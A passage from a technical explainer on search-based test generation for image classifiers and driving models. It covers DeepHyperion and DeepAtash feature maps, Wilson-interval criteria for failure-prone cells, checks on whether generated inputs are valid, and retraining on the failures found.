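where w is the width of the lane and d is the car's distance from the lane's centre at each moment. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays at most 1.5 metres from the centre scores 0.5, and one that strays 2.3 metres scores −0.3. A negative score counts as a misbehaviour. The simulator takes the car's centre of mass as its position, so a car can have its wheels over the line and still pass.

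### Comparison with two other generators

The digit classifier in the experiments was a standard convolutional network with a test accuracy of 99.8%. The driving model used DAVE-2, a network design from the chip company NVIDIA, and drove in the BeamNG simulator. Zohdinasab and colleagues did 30 one-hour runs of DeepHyperion on the digit classifier for each of the three feature pairs. On the driving model, they did ten ten-hour runs for each of five pairs. A driving test takes minutes, whereas the classifier classifies a digit in milliseconds.

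They compared it with two tools that had other aims. DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the model handles correctly and one that it doesn't, and tries to spread these pairs along the whole boundary between the two. DLFuzz (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) makes barely visible pixel changes that raise the network's confidence in wrong classes and activate selected neurons. Because DLFuzz works on single images and can't reshape a road, the researchers used it only for digits.

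All the tools had the same time, and the researchers placed their results on maps with up to 25 divisions per feature. They counted filled cells and failing cells, which are cells with at least one failing input. They also measured how far apart the failing cells were:

spread = average, over all failing cells, of the distance to the farthest other failing cell

Distance here is the number of steps along the rows and columns of the grid. For example, failing cells at (1, 1), (1, 3) and (5, 3) have farthest distances of 6, 4 and 6, so the spread is about 5.3. The researchers calculated the spread of filled cells in the same way.

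On the digit classifier, DeepHyperion found more than 100 failing cells for each of the three pairs of features. It did best with tilt and boldness, filling over 250 more cells than the next best tool and finding over 250 more failing cells. Its failing cells were significantly more spread out for every pair.

On the driving model, DeepHyperion found the most failing cells when it paired the car's average lane position with the variation in its steering, averaging 53.4 compared with about 5 for DeepJanus. With the weakest of the five feature pairs, it found 10.5. DeepHyperion filled at least 47 more cells than DeepJanus for all five pairs, and its failing cells were significantly more spread out for four of them.

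The total number of failing inputs differed even more. DeepHyperion generated between 1,163 and 7,292 misread digits per run, depending on the features, while DLFuzz generated 111 and DeepJanus 43. But these totals are a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a tool finds. A full map has 625 cells, so 7,292 failures average at least 11 per cell, and many of them are probably close variants of one another.

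The comparison also favoured DeepHyperion because it was designed to fill a feature map, whereas DeepJanus discards many of the inputs it generates. In a follow-up study, *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) also counted the discarded inputs. DeepJanus then matched an improved DeepHyperion in the number of map cells with driving failures for two of three feature pairs, but DeepHyperion kept its lead on digits. The evidence that illumination search finds a wider range of failures is therefore strong for the digit classifier and weaker for the driving model.

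*Two is Better Than One* (2023) later used DeepHyperion's search and maps to test driving models in two simulators.

### Which feature pairs separate failures from correct behaviour

A map of failures is more useful to a developer if some regions contain almost nothing but failures than if failures are scattered all over it. To look for such regions, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated each cell's misbehaviour probability from all the inputs generated during the search, including those that had lost their place in a cell. They marked a cell as error-prone if this probability exceeded 80% and the cell held enough inputs to make the figure reasonably certain.

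All three digit maps had several error-prone regions. One region contained thin digits that tilted left, and another contained thin digits with gaps in their strokes. The classifier also had trouble with bold fives in which part of the stroke closed into a loop. These fives looked like a 6 or a 9, and a person might hesitate over them too.

The driving maps differed more. Those that paired the car's average lane position with either steering variation or the radius of the tightest turn had a clear error-prone region. The map of turn count and tightest radius had no such region, even though DeepHyperion generated an average of 143 failing drives per run with that pair. A developer with only this map might conclude that no kind of road was especially dangerous, when adding a third property, such as the order of the turns, might have revealed one that was.

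In the follow-up study, drives with the same steering variation could succeed or fail depending on the car's lane position, so steering variation alone is not enough to predict failure.

The probabilities also don't estimate how often the model would fail in use. The search keeps making variants of inputs that are close to failing, so a cell's failure rate is probably higher than the rate for ordinary inputs with the same features.

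### A search that favours productive inputs

Picking cells at random wastes time on inputs whose variants never improve the map. The follow-up study introduced DeepHyperion-CS, which gives each input x a contribution score:

CS(x) = (number of variants of x that entered the map) / (number of times the search has picked x)

A variant enters the map if its cell is empty or if the model performs worse on it than on the input already there. Each input starts with a score of 1, so new inputs are more likely to be picked early. If an input's first variant enters the map but its second doesn't, its score falls to 0.5. In the experiments, the program picked inputs at random about half the time and was otherwise more likely to pick those with higher scores.

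The new version also stopped rewarding extreme failures. A failing input's score can't drop below −0.1, however far the car leaves its lane, so the search is less likely to keep replacing one failure with a worse one in the same cell.

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested this version on three pairs of digit features and three pairs of driving features. It found significantly more failing cells than the original for five of the six pairs and filled significantly more cells for four. The largest gain was over 120 additional failing cells, for tilt and discontinuity in digits. Many of these were in a region of strong leftward tilt that the original search had left empty, which shows that such digits were possible but the search had not reached them.

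### Laying the training data over the map

A map of generated tests shows where the model fails, but not whether the training data lacked examples there. A map of the training data alone shows which feature combinations are missing, but some of them may be impossible.

Putting the two on the same grid helps with both problems. If a cell has no training examples but the generator has filled it, the combination can occur, at least in the digits and roads that the program can draw, and the training set lacks it. If the generated input also fails, the developer has a gap, an example to add and evidence that the gap may matter. Zohdinasab and colleagues measured the number of new cells as

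expansion = |G − T|

where G is the set of cells that the generated inputs fill and T is the set that the training data fill.

DeepHyperion-CS added cells for all six feature pairs. The largest increase was for steering variation and the sharpest turn, where it filled up to 200% more cells than the training data. This increase was large partly because the training data covered so few cells. The driving model's training images came from drives on only 20 roads, so if each drive fills one cell, they fill at most 20 cells of the map. The MNIST training set is much larger and its creators chose it to be representative, but DeepHyperion-CS added cells there too.

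An empty cell on this map may mean that no training road produced that kind of driving, because steering variation is a property of the drive rather than the road. A developer therefore can't fill the cell just by drawing a road with the right shape.

The researchers then counted the failing cells in which the model had not failed on any training example. They separated cells with no training examples from cells where the model had handled every training example correctly.

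| Model | Feature pair | New failing cells without training examples | New failing cells with only correctly handled training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Discontinuity and boldness | 101.1 | 60.9 |
| Digits | Tilt and boldness | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| Digits | Tilt and discontinuity | 127.8 | 48.3 |
| Driving | Lane position and steering variation | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Driving | Lane position and number of turns | 11.2 | 9.5 |
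| Driving | Steering variation and sharpest turn | 12.1 | 0.0 |

The numbers are averages per run. For most pairs, there were clearly more new failures in cells without training examples, and Zohdinasab and colleagues concluded that failures are harder to provoke where the model has already handled training examples correctly. The counts are consistent with gaps in training data causing failures, but they don't establish it. The generator may simply have filled more cells without training examples, so a fair comparison would need the share of cells that failed in each group. Combinations missing from the training data may also be inherently harder to recognize, as a very thin, broken 5 is for people, and a model might misread them even after seeing many examples.

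## What an empty or failure-free region of the map shows

A feature map seems to sort feature combinations into those a model gets wrong, those it handles well and those nobody has tested. How far a developer can trust this sorting depends on how many inputs each cell of the map holds and how the generator made them.

### How many failures make a cell dark

A cell's misbehaviour probability is an observed share of failures, and it can be far from the rate that many more tests would give. A cell with one input that failed has a misbehaviour probability of 100%. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore also calculate a Wilson interval, a range of failure rates that fit the observed count. For *k* failures in *n* tests, with p = k/n, the two ends of the range are

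(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The constant z sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which all the examples below use. The simpler textbook range, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is useless when every test fails, because the square root is then zero and the range is 100% to 100% even after a single test. In that case, the lower end of the Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84), which rises gradually with more tests.

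A cell counts as dark if its misbehaviour probability is above 0.8 and the lower end of its interval is above 0.65.

| Failures | Tests | Misbehaviour probability | Lower end | Dark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.646 | No |
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.676 | Yes |
| 17 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.640 | No |
| 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.699 | Yes |
| 80 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.711 | No |

The formula treats the tests as independent, but the search makes new inputs by changing old ones. If eight failing digits in a cell are all slight variants of one original, they provide little more evidence than a single test, for which the lower end would be 0.21.

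Some cells will also turn dark by chance, because a map has so many cells. If a cell's true failure rate is 60%, eight independent tests would all fail about 1.7% of the time. Among 100 such cells, one or two would probably turn dark.

### What a grey cell rules out

If none of the *n* tests in a cell fail, the upper end of the interval is 3.84/(n + 3.84). The failure rate could still be as high as about 28% after ten tests without a failure, or about 2% after 200. A tester needs 73 tests without a failure to bring the upper end below 5%.

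In *DeepAtash*, Zohdinasab and colleagues define a grey cell as any cell that contains inputs and has a misbehaviour probability of 0.8 or less. A cell where 80 of 100 inputs failed is grey, and so is a cell where none of 200 did. They describe grey cells as combinations that the model generally handles correctly, but the definition doesn't guarantee this, so "not linked to failures" describes grey cells only loosely. Cells with seven failures in seven tests fit neither definition, because their failure rate is too high for grey and the lower end of their confidence interval is too low for dark.

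The breadth of the grey category affects how surprising a new failure is. DeepAtash later produced failing inputs in grey cells. Such a failure reveals something new if all the earlier inputs in the cell passed, but not if 60% of them had already failed.

### Failure rates in the search and in use

Running more tests doesn't remove the bias of a search that keeps making variants of failing inputs. Such a search can turn a cell dark even if the classifier correctly reads 99% of the digits that people would write with that cell's features.

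Finding no failures in a cell after an extensive search for them is better evidence of safety than finding none in the same number of random tests, because of the same bias. But the search may have tested the cell only a few times.

To decide which cells to fix, a developer also needs to know how often each combination comes up in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, calculate the overall probability of a wrong label as

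λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where λᵢ is the failure rate in cell i and Opᵢ is the share of inputs in use that fall in that cell. An invented example with three cells of a digit map shows the effect:

| Cell | Failure rate | Share of inputs now | Failures per 10,000 inputs | Share after a shift | Failures per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, strong left tilt (dark) | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 2% | 180 |
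| Thin, slight left tilt (grey) | 10% | 3% | 30 | 3% | 30 |
| Medium, upright (grey) | 0.5% | 40% | 20 | 38% | 19 |

The dark cell currently accounts for the fewest failures of the three, and the developer should start with the slightly tilted digits. If the strongly tilted digits become 20 times as common, they will account for most of the failures. The rates in this calculation must come from inputs like those the model receives in use. If the dark cell's 90% failure rate came from a search and the real rate is 30%, the cell currently accounts for 3 failures per 10,000 inputs, not 9.

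Zhao and colleagues also work out how uncertainty in the two estimates carries over to the result. If the errors in them are unrelated, the variance for one cell is

V[Opᵢλᵢ] = E[λᵢ]²V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]²V[λᵢ] + V[Opᵢ]V[λᵢ]

where E is the estimate and V its variance, the square of its standard error. Suppose the failure rate in the dark cell is 90% with a standard error of 5 points, and its share is 0.1% with a standard error of 0.05 points. The cell then causes 9 failures per 10,000 inputs, with a standard error of about 4.5. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the share. Hundreds of extra tests in the cell would barely reduce it, whereas a better record of what users actually write would.

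The cells in this method are much smaller than those of a feature map. In their main example, Zhao and colleagues divide a square filled with points of two classes into 62,500 cells, each so small that all its points should have the same correct label. They estimate each cell's share by smoothing the positions of the data points, so an empty cell can still have a small share if there are points nearby. This works only if the data are a random sample of what the model will receive. They acknowledge that this may not hold, since developers often collect equal numbers of each class for training.

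Empty cells are also difficult to assess because they contain no data point that shows the correct label. Zhao and colleagues run the model on random points from the cell and treat its most common answer as correct. They assume that the model does better than random guessing in every cell, but it may well do worse on a combination missing from its training data. If it gave the same wrong answer to 90% of the points in an empty cell, the method would treat that answer as correct and report a failure rate of 10%.

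### Why a cell is white

Some white cells represent combinations that cannot exist. The grid covers each feature from its lowest to its highest value, so its corners pair extremes that may never occur together. For instance, a very bold stroke tends to fill gaps, so a digit in a 28 by 28 pixel image can hardly be both very bold and very broken.

Other cells are white because the generator can't reach them. DeepAtash accepts a changed digit only if its Euclidean distance from the original, a measure of how much the two images differ overall, is less than 2. This rule is meant to keep a 5 recognisable as a 5, but it also keeps the generated digits close to the originals. If no 5 in the MNIST test set comes close to a combination of features, that gap may leave the cell white even though people write such fives.

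The remaining white cells mark feature combinations that are possible but missing from the map, such as the strong left tilts that DeepHyperion missed and DeepHyperion-CS later found. A tester can identify such a gap by checking whether another data set fills the cell or by asking someone to draw a digit with those features. A long search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the combination may be impossible or the generator may be unable to produce it.

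### How the choice of grid changes the result

The same tests can produce different maps. Suppose a search generates 40 left-tilted digits, 20 thin and 20 bold, and the classifier misclassifies all the thin ones and none of the bold ones.

| Division of the 40 digits | Result |
|---|---|
| One cell | 50% fail, so the cell is grey |
| One thin cell and one bold cell, 20 digits each | The thin cell is dark (lower end 0.84) and the bold cell is clean |
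| Four thin cells and four bold cells, 5 digits each | All inputs in the thin cells fail, but none of these cells is dark (lower end 0.57) |

A grid with only one cell hides a weak region by averaging its results with all the others, while the finest grid leaves too few tests in each cell to confirm the weakness. A tester who sees no cells with high failure rates should therefore try a coarser and a finer grid before concluding that the model has no weak region.

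Finer grids also require many more tests. With 25 ranges on each of two axes, running eight tests in every cell takes 5,000 tests. That is easy for a digit classifier, but simulated drives of three minutes each would take 250 hours. Running 200 tests per cell, enough to put an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate of a cell where no test fails, would take 125,000 tests for two features and more than three million for three.

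Zohdinasab and colleagues used only pairs of features because maps of two features are easier to draw and discuss, although their search works with more. A tester with many features can use combinatorial testing to reduce the number of tests. *CIT4DNN*, a test generator for neural networks, applies combinatorial testing to the latent space of a generative model, the compressed set of numbers from which the model produces an image. This covers many dimensions at once, but a latent dimension needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as boldness.

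A feature that is missing from the axes can hide a weakness just as a coarse grid can. Suppose 20% of the roads in a sharp-turn cell have a second turn immediately after the first. The car leaves its lane on 95% of these roads and on 5% of the others. The failure rate for the cell is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

so the cell is grey, even though one kind of road in it is almost certain to cause a failure. Something like this may be why the map of turn count and turn radius had no dark region. The rate also depends on the mix of roads. In a mountainous area where 60% of these roads have the second turn, it would be 0.59 with exactly the same model.

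### Generated inputs that are not real failures

A generator keeps the label "5" for an image of a 5 after moving its strokes. If the result looks like a 6, the map records a failure when the classifier correctly outputs "6" and a success when it wrongly outputs "5".

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often reported failures are false. They ran five generators on classifiers for MNIST digits, SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). One of the five, DeepJanus, edits curves and had no suitable way to represent ImageNet photographs, so it was run only on the digit tasks. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images per digit task, starting from a 5, and 20 for ImageNet where it was run, starting from a pizza.

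Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people online and showed each image to two of them. They counted an image as valid if both participants could assign it to a class of the task, and as keeping its label if that class was the original one. They excluded images on which the two participants disagreed.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST: valid / label kept | SVHN: valid / label kept | ImageNet: valid / label kept |
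|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | Latent numbers | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of an image generator | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

The second figure in each pair is a share of the valid images. On SVHN, people recognised most of Sinvad's images as house numbers, but only 9% of these still showed a 5, so most of the failures it reported there were not real failures.

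The DeepJanus result on MNIST is the most relevant to the digit maps, because DeepHyperion and DeepAtash edit digits in the same way as DeepJanus. It suggests that most failures on those maps are real. But DeepHyperion keeps the worst failure in each cell, while DeepJanus keeps digits near the boundary between right and wrong answers, so DeepHyperion's digits may be harder to recognise, especially in the extreme cells. Zohdinasab and colleagues inspected a set of *DeepAtash*'s generated inputs themselves and found that all were valid and had kept their labels.

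A moderate number of false failures can change a cell's colour. If 18 of 20 digits in a cell fail, the cell is dark. If six of the 18 no longer look like a 5, the tester should discard them, which leaves 12 failures among 14 digits. The lower end of the interval falls from 0.70 to 0.60, so the cell is no longer dark.

Checking every image by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automated validators. Both use an autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier and reject an input if the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and matched people's judgments 78% of the time. They rejected about two thirds of DeepXplore's MNIST digits, most of which people could read, apparently because the background was no longer completely black. On ImageNet they accepted every image, including the 40% of Sinvad images that people considered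 invalid. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed.

This kind of validator is particularly risky for anyone looking for gaps in training data. It measures how much an input resembles the training images, so it could reject a readable digit because those images lacked its combination of features.

Newer image generators have not solved the problem. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) combined the same search algorithm with variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models (which produce an image by gradually removing noise). They recruited 364 people to judge the resulting images. The table gives the share of misclassified images that were both valid and still in the original class, for the larger of two step sizes.

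| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36% | 44% | 14% |
| SVHN | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 60% | 44% | 86% |

These shares are somewhat too low, because the total includes images on which the two assessors disagreed. Even so, for most combinations of task and model, the assessors confirmed fewer than half of the reported failures as real. The most advanced model did worst on the simplest images. Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, plain images contain too little detail for the diffusion process.

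Restricting a generator to images closer to typical ones can raise the share that people accept as the intended class. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted 11 of 25 misclassified MNIST digits (44%) from an unrestricted generator and 80% from a restricted one. The assessors saw the intended class and only had to answer yes or no, which may have made them more lenient than people who choose the class themselves. The restriction also has a drawback for this purpose, because a generator that stays close to typical digits is less likely to reach rare combinations.

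Edits to real photographs have preserved labels at higher rates. *DILLEMA* (2025), which makes the edits with a language model and an image generator, reports that 299 of 300 altered ImageNet photographs kept their label. The 300 came from all the altered images, not just the misclassified ones, so label changes may be more common among the failures. In driving scenes, the road survived the edits in 98.9% of cases and pedestrians in 84.6%, but the pedestrian figure comes from only 13 usable answers (Wilson interval 58% to 96%). If an edit may have removed the pedestrian, the test result is weak evidence of how a model handles pedestrians in an unusual setting.

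Some images are ambiguous even to people, so *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets assessors answer "unsure" and reports the share of those answers separately. Ambiguous images become a bigger problem as classifiers improve. Riccio and Tonella found in their 2020 work on DeepJanus that inputs a good classifier failed on were more likely to be invalid than inputs a poor one failed on. Some cells may therefore stay dark however much training data a developer adds, because their digits are no longer readable.

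## Generating tests for chosen combinations in image classifiers

A search that fills a whole feature map may put only a few digits in the cell that matters most to a developer. If users have started to write thin, strongly tilted fives, the developer needs many varied tests of that kind. DeepAtash, the test generator that Zohdinasab and colleagues presented in 2023, searches only one cell, which the developer chooses by giving a range for each feature. It looks for digits within those ranges that the classifier misreads.

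### How the search works

DeepAtash uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes a group of candidates and keeps the best ones. The group consists of 100 digits, which start as fives from the MNIST test set. Like DeepHyperion, DeepAtash edits a digit by moving a control point of the curves that form its strokes.

The search scores each digit in three ways. The first score is its distance from the target cell, which should be as small as possible. Suppose the target range for feature i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ and has width sᵢ = uᵢ − lᵢ. For a digit with value xᵢ, the distance along that feature is

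- ⌈(lᵢ − xᵢ)/sᵢ⌉ if the value is below the range
- 0 if it is inside the range
- ⌈(xᵢ − uᵢ)/sᵢ⌉ if it is above the range

The brackets mean rounding up, and the total distance is the sum over the features. For example, suppose the target cell runs from 2 to 6 on the first feature and from 6 to 8 on the second, and an input has the values 8 and 3. The first value is 2 above a range of width 4, which gives 0.5 and rounds up to 1. The second is 3 below a range of width 2, which gives 1.5 and rounds up to 2. The input is therefore 1 + 2 = 3 cells from the target. Because of the rounding, a digit that moves towards the target gets a better score only when it crosses into another cell.

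The second score is the margin, which should be as low as possible and is negative when the classifier misreads the digit. The third score is the distance between the digit and the most similar one that the search has already saved, so a near-copy of one saved digit scores badly however much it differs from the rest.

After scoring the starting digits, DeepAtash repeats these steps for an hour:

1. Copy all 100 digits and move one control point in each copy. If a copy fails the validity check, try another change.
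2. Replace up to ten of the worst digits in the original group with new ones made from other test-set fives, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
3. Score the originals and the copies, and consider those in the target cell or directly next to it for an archive of the best digits found so far.
4. Select 100 digits from the originals and copies for the next round.

The archive holds up to 81 digits. Once it is full, DeepAtash compares each new digit with the worst one there, which is the one farthest from the target or, in a tie, the one most similar to another saved digit. It keeps whichever of the two is closer to the target. If both are equally close, it keeps the one with the lower margin, and if the margins are also equal, the more unusual one. Because distance to the target is compared first, a digit inside the target cell that the classifier reads correctly can replace a misread digit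 from a neighboring cell. At the end of the hour, DeepAtash discards every archived digit that the classifier reads correctly.

### Which version of the search works best

Zohdinasab and colleagues tried two ways of selecting digits for the next round. The single-objective search uses only the distance from the target, although its archive still uses the other two scores. The multi-objective search uses all three scores and prefers digits that no other digit dominates. One digit dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A correctly read digit inside the target cell doesn't dominate a misread digit two cells away, because each is better on one score, so both can be selected for the next round.

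They also compared three ways of measuring the difference between two digits. The first compares their pixels, the second compares the short codes an autoencoder compresses them into, and the third compares heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's answer. The table gives the average number of misread digits per run across nine target cells.

| Selection | Difference measured on | In or next to the target | In the target |
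|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | Pixels | 34.7 | 17.4 |
| Distance only | Autoencoder codes | 33.6 | 17.2 |
| Distance only | Heatmaps | 18.2 | 3.0 |
| All three scores | Pixels | 29.3 | 6.9 |
| All three scores | Autoencoder codes | 41.0 | 16.0 |
| All three scores | Heatmaps | 22.6 | 2.7 |

The multi-objective search with autoencoder codes found the most failures in and around the target, and Zohdinasab and colleagues used it for the rest of their experiments. But the simpler search, with either pixels or autoencoder codes, did just as well at finding failures inside the chosen cell. The differences between these three versions in the last column were not statistically significant.

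Heatmaps did worst with both kinds of selection. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may leave out useful information about the image, or that calculating them may take too much of the hour.

### Failures in dark, grey and white cells

Zohdinasab and colleagues chose the nine target cells from maps that DeepHyperion had produced earlier, taking one dark, one grey and one white cell for each of three pairs of features. They ran DeepAtash ten times on each target, for an hour per run. For comparison, they ran the untargeted DeepHyperion for the same time and with the same starting digits. Zohdinasab later specified that the comparison used the improved version, DeepHyperion-CS.

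The table shows the average number of misread digits per run. The larger figure in each pair includes digits in or next to the target, and the one in brackets includes only those in the target.

| Target | Features | DeepAtash | DeepHyperion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Discontinuity and boldness | 50.5 (46.8) | 18.3 (2.3) |
| Dark | Discontinuity and tilt | 55.3 (1.2) | 37.6 (2.4) |
| Dark | Tilt and boldness | 64.3 (15.6) | 13.8 (2.7) |
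| Grey | Discontinuity and boldness | 53.4 (28.4) | 22.7 (3.7) |
| Grey | Discontinuity and tilt | 20.5 (4.7) | 24.7 (1.1) |
| Grey | Tilt and boldness | 19.2 (6.8) | 2.2 (0.1) |
| White | Discontinuity and boldness | 29.6 (10.4) | 11.9 (0) |
| White | Discontinuity and tilt | 25.1 (1.7) | 20.7 (0) |
| White | Tilt and boldness | 51.0 (28.0) | 0.8 (0) |

DeepAtash found failures in all three grey cells. It found the most, 28.4 per run, in the cell for discontinuity and boldness, but DeepHyperion also found 3.7 per run there. The grey cell for tilt and boldness is more informative because DeepHyperion found only one misread digit there in ten runs, an average of 0.1, while DeepAtash found 6.8 per run. A tester who relied on DeepHyperion's untargeted search could easily have thought this combination was safe.

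These counts don't give a failure rate, because DeepAtash discards the digits that the classifier reads correctly. DeepHyperion's low counts in the grey cells may be partly due to a lack of tests, since the researchers chose cells where it had generated few digits.

In the white cells, DeepAtash found up to 28.0 misread digits per run and DeepHyperion found none. This shows that the combinations can occur, at least in digits that the program can draw, and that the classifier can fail on them. The result is weaker evidence that DeepAtash is the better tool, because earlier DeepHyperion runs had left these cells empty and further runs could be expected to do the same.

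The comparison also favours DeepAtash because it spent the whole hour on one cell, while DeepHyperion spread the same hour over the entire map. Running DeepAtash for an hour on every cell of a 625-cell map would take 26 days. The results therefore support using DeepAtash for a few chosen combinations, not as a replacement for searching the whole map.

Zohdinasab and colleagues write that DeepAtash outperformed DeepHyperion on every target, but their figures show two exceptions, both for the combination of discontinuity and tilt. DeepHyperion found more failures inside the dark cell (2.4 against 1.2) and more in and around the grey one (24.7 against 20.5). DeepAtash often came close to the dark cell without reaching it, and only about 2% of the failures it found when targeting this cell were inside it. The single-objective search with autoencoder codes found 10.2 failures inside the dark cell.

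On average, DeepAtash found about 12 times as many misread digits inside the targets as DeepHyperion did. The paper's headline figure of up to 29 times appears to come from tests on a second classifier, which labels film reviews as positive or negative. For one target, DeepAtash found 32.0 misclassified reviews per run, compared with 1.1 for DeepHyperion.

The researchers also measured how varied the failures were, because many copies of nearly the same digit would be of little use. They placed the digits from both tools on a two-dimensional plot, with similar digits close together, and divided the plot into clusters. A tool's diversity is the share of clusters that contain at least one of its digits. Inside the targets, diversity averaged 0.55 for DeepAtash and 0.10 for DeepHyperion. Part of this gap reflects the difference in the counts, because a tool that finds more digits has more chances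 to reach each cluster.

### Whether the targets were gaps in the training data

*DeepAtash* describes its target combinations as under-represented during development, but it bases this on counts of digits that DeepHyperion generated. Those counts don't show whether the MNIST training set lacked the combinations.

Zohdinasab and colleagues could have checked this by placing the training fives on the same grid, as in their follow-up study of DeepHyperion, and comparing the results for cells with many, few and no training examples. Without that comparison, the experiments show that DeepAtash can find failures for a chosen combination, but not that a shortage of training data caused those failures.

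All the starting digits were fives, so the results also don't show whether the classifier would misread a 3 or a 7 with the same tilt and boldness.

### Training the classifier on the failures

Zohdinasab and colleagues then tested whether training on the misread digits could improve the classifier. For each pair of features, they collected the failures in and around the targets and split them in half. They added one half to the original training set, trained the classifier for six more epochs (passes through the training data), and kept the other half for testing. They repeated this procedure ten times for each run.

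| Features | Accuracy on held-out generated digits, before and after | Accuracy on the MNIST test set, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity and boldness | 0% → 99.92% | 99.11% → 99.23% |
| Discontinuity and tilt | 0% → 99.65% | 99.11% → 99.24% |
| Tilt and boldness | 0% → 99.02% | 99.11% → 99.23% |

Accuracy started at 0% because DeepAtash had kept only the digits that the classifier misread. The increase to 99% therefore means that training corrected almost all of these failures, not that accuracy on all digits with these features rose by 99 percentage points.

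Some of these failures might have disappeared without the added digits. The search stops lowering a digit's margin when time runs out, so some of the misread digits may be only just across the boundary between two classes. Any further training moves that boundary slightly. Zohdinasab and colleagues don't report results from training the classifier for six more epochs on the original data alone, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the added digits.

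The held-out digits were also closely related to the added ones, because both came from the same searches and could include variants of the same original 5. A classifier that had learned to recognise one variant might recognise another without learning much about thin or tilted fives in general. Keeping all variants of one original in the same set would have made the test harder, and testing on fives written by new people would have made it harder still.

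A related problem affects accuracy on the MNIST test set, which rose by 0.12 or 0.13 percentage points, or 12 or 13 more correct answers out of 10,000. Zohdinasab and colleagues found the increase statistically significant and suggest that training on unusual combinations helped the classifier generalise. But the generated digits were made from fives in the same test set, and the validity check kept them close to the originals. Fine-tuning therefore gave the classifier slightly altered copies of some test images, with their correct labels. This may explain part of the increase, and the six extra epochs of training may too.

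All the added digits also had the label "5", so the classifier may have become more likely to output "5" for any digit with the target features. That would raise its accuracy on the held-out fives. The result on the MNIST test set shows that this didn't cause many new errors on ordinary digits. It is weaker evidence about unusual ones, such as a thin, tilted 6, because the test set may contain very few of them.

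Wrong labels could have a similar effect. Riccio and Tonella found that people read a few of the fives from DeepJanus as other digits. If the same happened here, fine-tuning would teach the classifier to call some other digits "5", and the held-out test would count those answers as correct.

The experiment shows that a small number of added images can have a large effect on chosen failures. Even pooled across all runs for a pair of features, the added digits would equal only about 1% of the 60,000 original training images. The results also show no sign of a drop in overall accuracy.

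### Choosing combinations that are rare in the data set

In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) chose their targets by counting how often combinations appeared in the data set. They measured the thickness, slant and height of MNIST digits and looked for rare pairs of a digit and a property, such as very thick sevens or nines that lean far to the left. They picked six at random from the pairs that made up less than about 1% of the data.

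They fine-tuned a general image generator on the MNIST images that matched each pair. They then gave the generator a written description, such as a 7 that is very thick, and generated 1,000 new images, repeating this ten times for each pair. DeepHyperion-CS rarely produced digits that matched the descriptions, but it had no way to target them.

The classifier was 99.49% accurate on ordinary test images. On the generated digits, it was about 97% accurate for five of the six pairs and less than 90% accurate for the sixth, very thick sevens. Unlike DeepAtash, this method doesn't search for failures, so its results are closer to the failure rate on typical digits of each kind. The results suggest that a combination can be rare in a data set without being a serious weakness.

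The error rate of about 3% on those five pairs is still roughly six times the classifier's usual rate. Some of this increase may be false alarms, because a generated image that doesn't match its description can make a correct answer look like an error. Mozumder and colleagues examined 30 failures from each of ten cases with a pass rate below 90%, including some from collections of faces and driving scenes. They estimated that false alarms made up less than 11.5% of all the tests in each case.

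That figure can make the failures look more reliable than they are, because it is a share of all tests, including those the model passed. In one driving case, the images were supposed to show a clear road at a green light. False alarms made up 11.3% of the tests, but all 30 failures that the researchers examined had a vehicle close ahead. A developer who responded by collecting more training images of clear roads would have been fixing the wrong problem.

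The results for rare pairs of features in the face images are harder to interpret. A classifier that detects glasses had a pass rate below 90% for people with glasses and a hat, and for people with glasses and brown hair. But its overall accuracy was only 90.34%, so a pass rate slightly below 90% would not show that these pairs were unusually difficult.

The generator in *RBT4DNN* works with photographs, but it has to learn from examples of the chosen combination. The rare digit pairs each had some images, though fewer than 300. DeepAtash can produce a combination that has no examples by editing digits from other cells, but it needs a representation that a program can edit, such as curves. It also has to run the model many times, so Zohdinasab and colleagues developed a separate version for simulated driving.

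Both methods also require the developer to choose which features to combine. Detect, the tool from *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, can help with this. It changes one feature of a generated photograph at a time and checks how the classifier's score changes. In tests of a classifier that detects glasses, changing features such as the eyebrows or the sunlight lowered its confidence and sometimes caused a wrong answer. A developer could then generate or collect more images that combine glasses with those features.

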